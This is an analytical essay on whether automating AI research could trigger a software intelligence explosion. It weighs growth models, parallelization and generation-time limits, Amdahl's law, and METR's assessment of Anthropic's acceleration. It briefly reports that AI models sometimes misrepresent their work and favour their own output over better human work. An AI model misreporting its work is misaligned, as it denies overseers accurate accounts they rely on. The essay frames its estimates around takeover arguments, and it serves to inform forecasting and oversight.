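If each experiment depends on the last, a company can have far more researchers than it can use. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, that would be a 10,000-fold increase. With a λ of 0.7, which already allows for duplicated work, the growth law implies progress about 630 times as fast. A year of today's progress would then take about 14 hours, but a single large training run takes much longer than that.

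The automated workforce would also keep growing. The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, partly because hardware became cheaper. At those rates, the same budget would buy a hundred times as many automated researchers in eight months to about two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

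### How many researchers can work at once?

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. He starts from the fact that a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, whereas a factory that doubles every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods.

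The growth law allows for some of this through λ, but it sets no upper limit on the pace of progress. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether the company goes from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would first have to build it.

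Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the usual model. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work side by side. The simulator is one example of such technology. Another is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, which lets a single project make productive use of more compute. The outcome of the feedback loop then depends on how fast this technology improves:

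- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the limit makes no difference, and progress accelerates as in the usual model.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still accelerates, though more gradually.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

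Trammell's article gives no numbers for these cases, but the growth law can illustrate them. This example assumes that λ = 1 and β = 0.72, so r is 1.39. It also assumes that the first doubling of the software level takes 4.5 months and that the company already has as many researchers as it can use.

| Rise in the number of usable researchers when software doubles | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Pace reaches ten times the start |
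|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 23 months |
| 80% | 92% | 48 months |
| 65% | 100% | never |

A modest shortfall in coordination doubles the time the acceleration takes, and a slightly larger one stops it. Historical estimates of r are little help in telling which row applies. Trammell thinks coordination has usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the main constraint, so past data contain few cases in which the ceiling mattered. In his model, an r below 1 still counts against an explosion, but an r above 1 is not enough to show that one would happen.

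In AI research, he finds two reasons why a company can't run every experiment at once. First, training consists partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Second, a million researchers would each need something different to do, and they would have to learn from one another's results.

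Machines may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. A company that could use only 200,000 of its 20 million automated researchers would still have a hundred times the staff of the company with 2,000 people. The ceiling is a stronger objection to endless acceleration than to a large initial speed-up.

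Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. Trammell considers this lack of variety a severe limitation today but expects developers to make their models more varied. A company could also use its surplus compute to run better AI researchers instead of more of them, and his limit on the number of researchers would not apply to that gain.

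Nobody has measured the limit on how much adding AI agents can speed up research. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. The experimenters could then improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changes, which is what distinguishes his three cases.

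A larger group of agents also gets further and so reaches harder problems. Those problems, rather than a failure to work in parallel, might explain a disappointing result from a thousand agents. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same level of efficiency would help, since all the groups would then have faced similar problems. But we would still learn more from the experiment about coordination than about the wait for large training runs, because it uses a small model, which trains quickly.

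### How long does each round take?

Waiting time is the subject of Ord's main theorem. Most models of the feedback loop treat improvement as continuous, as if each small discovery made the researchers better at once. Ord instead divides the loop into rounds. In each round, an AI system produces an improved successor, and the length of the round is the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

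1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. The gains, added together, eventually exceed every fixed level.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and together they raise capability above every level.

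If the rounds don't shorten fast enough, capability never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. Suppose that the rounds take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, each equal to 12 months divided by the number of the round. Their total length grows without limit, so only a finite number fit into any period. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 24 months. Capability then becomes infinite within that time even if the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their sum also grows without limit.

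The theorem is about growth to infinity, which a takeover argument doesn't need. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Capability rises 22-fold in the first year. If the factors keep growing in the same way, it rises 315-fold in the second, whereas exponential growth would give the same factor every year. This growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord concludes that such growth is the normal case for a loop with separate rounds.

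Improving automated researchers in fixed rounds delays growth. In the example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, continuous improvement raises the software level about 370-fold in 17 months and makes it infinite after 19. If the company can replace its automated researchers with better ones only every three months, and nothing else changes, the 370-fold gain takes about 27 months. The software level then rises fivefold in the next three months and more than eightfold in the three after that. Ten months of extra warning could matter a great deal to a regulator, but the end of the period would be no easier to manage.

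Three months is a realistic length for a round that includes a large training run, but Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such runs would slow an intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's analysis, treat the months of retraining and the compute needed for experiments as the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. Their main answer to the retraining obstacle is that better algorithms reduce the computation a training run needs, so runs could become progressively shorter. But the more of an efficiency gain a company uses to shorten runs, the less remains for making the model more capable. If it makes training eight times as efficient and finishes a run in a quarter of the time, only a factor of two is left for capability.

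Developers can also improve an already trained model by fine-tuning it on new examples, prompting it better, or building scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and organises its work. According to Eth and Davidson, a single such technique often improves performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. These improvements take far less than three months. But gains in one domain don't necessarily carry over to all of AI research, and Ord doubts that the shortest loops could continue for long by themselves. An AI system might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but the underlying model would stay the same and the improvements would soon run out.

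Ord expects every loop to have some minimum length. Suppose the first round takes 13 weeks and each later one takes 20% less time. If the shortening never stopped, infinitely many rounds would fit into 65 weeks. If no round can take less than a week, the company reaches that minimum after twelve rounds, or about 14 months. From then on, if each round brings the same percentage gain, growth is ordinary exponential growth, with a round every week instead of every quarter.

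Ord finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while machines take over from people and the rounds get shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some limit on capability. On this view, the peak speed depends more on the length of the shortest useful round than on r. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times for both pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

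### What if people still do a tenth of the work?

The examples so far assume that AI systems do all the research. Suppose instead that a project takes a researcher 100 days, and that AI can do 90 days of that work. If the AI works ten times as fast as the researcher, the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast as before. If it works a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, or 9.2 times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time at all, the researcher's ten days would remain, so the project would be ten times as fast.

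Computer designers call this rule Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI accelerates, and S is how many times faster that share becomes. The overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1−f), however large S gets. When f is 40% and S is 90, the work as a whole goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Once machines are much faster than people, further increases in S add little, and the overall speed-up depends almost entirely on f.

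A speed-up capped at tenfold might still be fast enough for a takeover argument. The cap would be a stronger objection if people still did a third of the work, because the speed-up then couldn't exceed threefold.

The calculation also holds the human share fixed, and Duraisamy calls it simplistic for that reason. If AI takes over half of the remaining human work, the cap on the speedup rises from 10 to 20, and the next halving raises it to 40. If the human share halved every year, the pace of research could double every year, and software would improve faster than exponentially while people were still involved. But one task that always needs a person, such as a legally required approval, would eventually stop the cap from rising. If that task took 1% of the original research time, research could become at most 100 times as fast.

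Companies might also work around a slow human task. For instance, if senior researchers can't review every proposed experiment, automated researchers could run more experiments without review and discard the failures. That would waste some compute, but the human task would no longer hold up the project. Amdahl's law assumes that such substitution is impossible. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones argues that how far AI accelerates a field depends on the strength of bottlenecks, as well as on the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them.

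### Can hardware research help?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general treatment of partial automation. It models a network of research sectors in which ideas get harder to find in every sector, but progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. Better chips, for instance, help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

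In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of research in the other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks from unautomated tasks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

A small amount of automation outside software can matter because its feedback loop adds to the one in software. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note that draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, explains this in terms of r. Suppose that each doubling of research effort eventually brings 0.9 doublings of software quality, so that progress from software alone would slow. If the same doubling of effort also brings 0.2 doublings of chip performance, the two together multiply the automated workforce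 by 2^1.1, which is more than the original doubling, so progress accelerates.

The note puts r for chip technology at roughly 4. It starts from an estimate of 5 for all inputs to hardware research and reduces this to 3, because only about 60% of those inputs are human thought. It then doubles the figure, since better chips allow both more researchers and more capable ones, and lowers it to roughly 4 because easy improvements are running out. If AI did 5% of chip research, and its work combined smoothly with that of people, it would contribute about 5% of 4, or 0.2, to the total, which is the amount in the example above. The calculation only illustrates the mechanism, since the simulation has its own calibration.

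Forethought also considers a third loop, chip production, in which robots build chip factories and more robots. It estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It gives software and chip technology together a 75% chance, and all three 90%. These are informal judgements, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

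Hardware improvements make acceleration more likely, but it won't necessarily happen soon. Ord notes that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, whereas a better pretraining method takes months. New chip designs for existing factories fall in between. A fading software loop that depends on hardware for its last 0.2 would have to wait for chips in every round.

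The six-year result needs the same caution, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, and whether and when that will happen is a large part of the dispute. The simulation also ends at the kind of infinity that Ord's theorem makes hard to reach, since no factory can shorten its production cycle towards zero. These objections do not undermine the qualitative finding that unautomated tasks slow an explosion without necessarily preventing it. Whether they would prevent it depends on how quickly the human share falls, and Chan and colleagues write that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

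### Which research tasks are still hard?

Some evidence comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), in which Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and graders hold the results to the standard that Epoch AI expects of its staff.

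None of six recent models met that standard on any task in the November results, which are reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models came closest when analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

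The AI systems' weaknesses in the research tasks were mostly in judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could be especially harmful in a feedback loop without human researchers, because the AI systems would decide which results to build on.

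According to interviews in Owen's study, this kind of judgement takes up little of a researcher's time, so the limit Amdahl's law sets on the speed-up might be high. If judgement accounted for 5% of the time, automating everything else could make research up to 20 times as fast. But people currently have to do more than make these judgements. Chan and colleagues note that models sometimes misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days. Someone has to find such failures before the next experiment relies on the faulty work.

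Epoch AI is also a small group that studies AI and does not train frontier models. Its work is harder to score automatically than much of the work at AI companies, where an engineer who speeds up a training run can measure the gain directly. The test may therefore understate how much of a company's research AI can do, while fairly representing the part that would remain unautomated.

The unautomated part of research may be shrinking quickly. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, first tried to automate his own job, the models failed every task. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. By October 2026 the best models averaged 65%, and the best average in November was 17 points higher, though a few weeks and a handful of tasks are too little to establish a trend. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled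 about every three months since 2024. If that trend continues, AI systems would be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028.

Neither measure directly shows how much of the work humans still do. A model that improves from 65% to 82% on a task may save its supervisor some corrections, but she still has to check the whole result. Her share of the work falls sharply only when the model is reliable enough for her to stop checking.

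## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

In 2026, AI companies and METR began to measure how much faster research goes when AI does part of it. The results range from about twice to twelve times as fast, largely because they are measures of different things. A company can count the code its staff produce, ask researchers how much AI speeds up their work, or track how quickly its models improve. The feedback loop depends on the models' rate of improvement, which has risen the least of the three.

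### Code and time saved

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A research update in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in a standard benchmark.

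Even so, an eightfold rise is hard to dismiss. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if output grows with the square root of code and the square root of all other work, eight times the code brings about 2.8 times the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is doubtful for at least part of the period, since many Anthropic staff in late 2025 thought Claude's code was still worse than human code.

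Researchers can ask people how much time AI saves them instead of counting lines of code, but the answers can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI systems have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is not a guide to how AI tools affect developers' speed now, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

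Time saved also differs from value gained. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for such a gap is that AI makes it easy to do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years, but they didn't advance Anthropic's most important research by four years.

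Anthropic's internal polls produced much higher figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, the claim means AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls that very unlikely.

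METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in the company's February risk report. It found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

OpenAI has published comparable figures. Its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone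 on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the agents' role grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but that they still rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic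 provided free use of its models for the analysis.

METR measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The interval also rests on one assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because a point on the index has no natural size, so steady progress looks like acceleration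 if the scale is stretched at the top.

The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, so the comparison may exaggerate the speedup in the following year.

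After weighing the index alongside other evidence, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks. News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that qualification and said the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly.

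### A jump or a lasting change?

A single unusually good model could produce a high average rate for a year without a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit this interpretation, with a jump at Mythos and the same rate as before otherwise. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which it dated from when most Anthropic employees gained access. The newer models' scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a jump.

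A combination of the two is possible. LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Mythos is a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier Opus series, which could explain a jump. On this reading, research has accelerated, but by less than the headline figure.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

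According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

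The 80% figure helps reconcile METR's result with an apparently lower one from Anthropic. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's new risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. METR compared the company's pace with its own past pace. If that pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so both statements could be true.

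However, Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. Brinsa reports that a confidential version of the August report put the central estimate just below two and said that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to automation. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July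 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered but not what it concealed. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence alone supports some acceleration, of uncertain size. Confidence in a doubling, and in AI as its main cause, depends on trusting METR's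 judgement.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If progress has doubled, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both software and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply the whole increase. If each had contributed half of the old pace, for instance, software would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share of it.
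2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and progress grows with the square root of labour, a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra thinks the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. The tenfold figure is close to the average of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff gave in informal Slack polls in October. But Brinsa notes that METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

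The calculation also bears on the dispute about experiment compute. Cotra's square root corresponds to ρ = 0 in the CES formula. With ρ = −0.4, the value from manufacturing, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 22 times as much labour, even without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. That is almost twice the gain that Anthropic's staff report, and their reports are probably too high. Either compute limits AI research less than the manufacturing figure implies, or the pace of software progress has not tripled.

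### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that acceleration is self-sustaining. Each gain in capability makes AI systems more useful for research but uses up some of the easier improvements. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They calculate from the productivity gains AI engineers report that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising.

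Over ten points, productivity would have to rise fourfold to keep up with the growing difficulty, but growth of 9% a point compounds to only a 2.4-fold rise. If staff and hardware stayed fixed and progress were proportional to research productivity, the pace after ten points would be a little under 60% of the starting pace. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

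Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reaches a more sceptical conclusion with the same model. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% would take less than a doubling. Such a large disagreement between people using the same model shows how little the available data constrain the answer. Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but this was before METR's assessment, when a jump at Mythos could still explain the public scores.

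METR's finding is the most important reply to that last claim, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) has since questioned whether benchmark scores reflect real research. It compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implied that by September the best models could, 80% of the time, complete tasks that take a person about 27 hours. The figure was about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and about 9 minutes for Google's. Comparing estimates for the same models narrowed the gap to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

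Critics replied that the index might be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks might have been impossible. Impossible tasks would lower the success rate at every task length, and results based on an 80% success standard are sensitive to that. Low reliability also doesn't rule out a large speed-up, since an agent that fails a third of the time can still save days if its mistakes are easy to spot. Still, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that doubling the pace of well-specified tasks doubles the pace of everything research requires.

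Counting discoveries would avoid some of these problems, because it measures research results rather than test scores. In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had accelerated them. Public records are a limited guide to the loop inside AI companies, though, because the companies keep many training methods secret.

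METR's assessment is more recent than Cunningham and colleagues' paper, but it doesn't clearly raise their 9% estimate. That estimate is a ratio, and both parts of it have risen, since researchers report larger gains but capability has also grown faster. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, so it would have gained about 17 points between the staff polls of March and October. Over those months the reported productivity gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold, or 6.7% a point. If the true gain in March was only twofold, the figure is 11%. To average 15%, the reported gain would have had to grow from fourfold to more than fortyfold. The polls are too rough for a precise estimate, and Anthropic's index may not be on quite the same scale as Epoch AI's. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the loop has crossed the threshold.

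### What self-sustaining acceleration would look like

Progress could double even if the loop were too weak to keep accelerating without growth in Anthropic's staff and computing power. Three patterns over the next few years would point to different conclusions:

- If AI's contribution stops growing, the pace should drift back towards its old level as ideas get harder to find.
- If the pace stays at about twice its old level, AI's contribution must still be growing, but only enough to offset the increasing difficulty.
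- If the pace keeps climbing, say to three times its old level and then to five, while staff and computing power grow no faster than before, the loop may be sustaining itself.

Even the third pattern would not be conclusive, because ordinary growth in staff and computing power might be making up for a weak feedback loop. Researchers would have to estimate how much those inputs contributed and subtract it.

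METR's main analysis can't distinguish these patterns, because it fits one rate of progress before October 2025 and another afterwards, and a single rate can't show whether progress kept speeding up within the later period. The earlier Anthropic figures that Mowshowitz mentions, at least 1.5 and about 1.7, don't show this either, because they estimate much the same change from different sets of models. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

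Another year of scores would help if the tests still separate better models from worse ones. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests were starting to saturate, which lowered its confidence in its estimate of the speed-up. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

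## How large and how broad would the capability gain be?

Even if the feedback loop sustained itself, the equations for it would describe only software efficiency. Takeover arguments depend on AI systems far exceeding people at abilities such as planning, persuasion, hacking and invention. Whether efficiency gains would produce such systems depends on how far software could improve before progress runs out, and on whether better software would improve all of these abilities or only some.

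### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the scenario Forethought's interviewers had described. In it, 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every researcher at a company. The company's compute then stays fixed, and better software enlarges the automated workforce, as in the growth law. The simulation adds a limit on how far software can improve. Each time software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at that limit.

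They report the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, and assume that software and compute each supplied half of that progress. With compute fixed, software has to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its old pace. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they found plausible:

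| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They have little confidence in the exact figures, but they think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before. They don't expect it to be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to go from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more to reach o3, a reasoning model. The simulated company would start with systems that already match its human researchers.

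### Where the inputs come from

The first input is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over the research. When Forethought asked five researchers directly, their answers implied a tenfold speed-up. Their estimates of the separate sources of the gain implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic calculation gives 15-fold, the product of a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

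To estimate the returns to research effort, they began with the r of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it much as Eth and Davidson had. They doubled it to account for more capable researchers, raised it to about 4 for gains made after training, and cut it to 1.7 to account for fixed hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI does all the research. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

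How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning, which they estimate takes about 10^24 computing operations over 30 years. If training the first fully automated researcher took 10^28 operations, it would be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap of anywhere from a hundred to a million times.

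People don't learn as efficiently as possible either. They spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, they rarely get the best teaching material, and they die before their brains have taken in all they could. Brains also have physical constraints that software can avoid. Davidson and Houlden guess a factor for each of these and several other shortcomings, and arrive at a further gain of between 10^4 and 10^10, which brings the total to between 10^6 and 10^16. Effective compute, which combines hardware and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They acknowledge that these gains would be much larger than any on record, where the best example is a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years.

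The last input is how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up software progress by 23%.

### Which input matters most?

Davidson and Houlden don't rank the inputs, but their equations are simple enough to run with one input changed at a time. With every input at its median, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress. Moving each input to the ends of its range gives approximately these results:

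| Input | Range | First-year progress at the low end | First-year progress at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 years | 10.8 years |
| Initial speed-up of software | 2 to 32 times | 1.1 years | 6.5 years |
| Distance to the limits | 6 to 16 years of progress | 3.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Returns to parallel labour | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |

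The returns to research effort, r, affect the result most, but the highest value, 3.6, is hard to believe because it implies that software would at one point double in less than an hour. Davidson and Houlden tested a version that allows for the time needed to train new models, and the chance of three years of progress in one year fell only from 57% to 56%. However, that version lets training runs shorten without limit. If rounds of research have a minimum length, as Ord expects, the fastest simulated explosions couldn't happen.

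The initial speed-up accounts for most of the median result. If software improves eight times as fast as before, one year brings four years of overall progress, even if the pace never rises again. Further acceleration adds less than half a year of progress. To reject the median forecast, a skeptic would therefore have to dispute the initial speed-up as well as the loop's ability to sustain itself.

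It is open to dispute because the researchers were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, and because the economic calculation sets σ to 1, which rules out a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. If ρ is −0.4, the value for manufacturing, and the weights are equal, 900 times the labour would raise research effort less than fivefold. At a constant pace, that would produce about 2.4 years of progress in one year.

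The distance to the limits matters more for the largest gains. If the limits were only six years of progress away, ten years of progress in one year would be impossible, whatever the other inputs were. Davidson and Houlden single out this distance as especially uncertain, so their 18% estimate for the ten-year gain is much less secure than their 57% estimate for a smaller one.

### More researchers or better ones?

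Ord points out that if A measures only how cheaply a company can run AI researchers of fixed ability, the growth equations describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He considers such a model something of a lower bound. At every stage the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine both kinds of improvement.

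Suppose first that a hundredfold gain in efficiency makes models cheaper to run. A company with 10,000 automated researchers could then run a million, each as capable as before. At Davidson and Houlden's median value for parallel labour, software progress would become about four times as fast.

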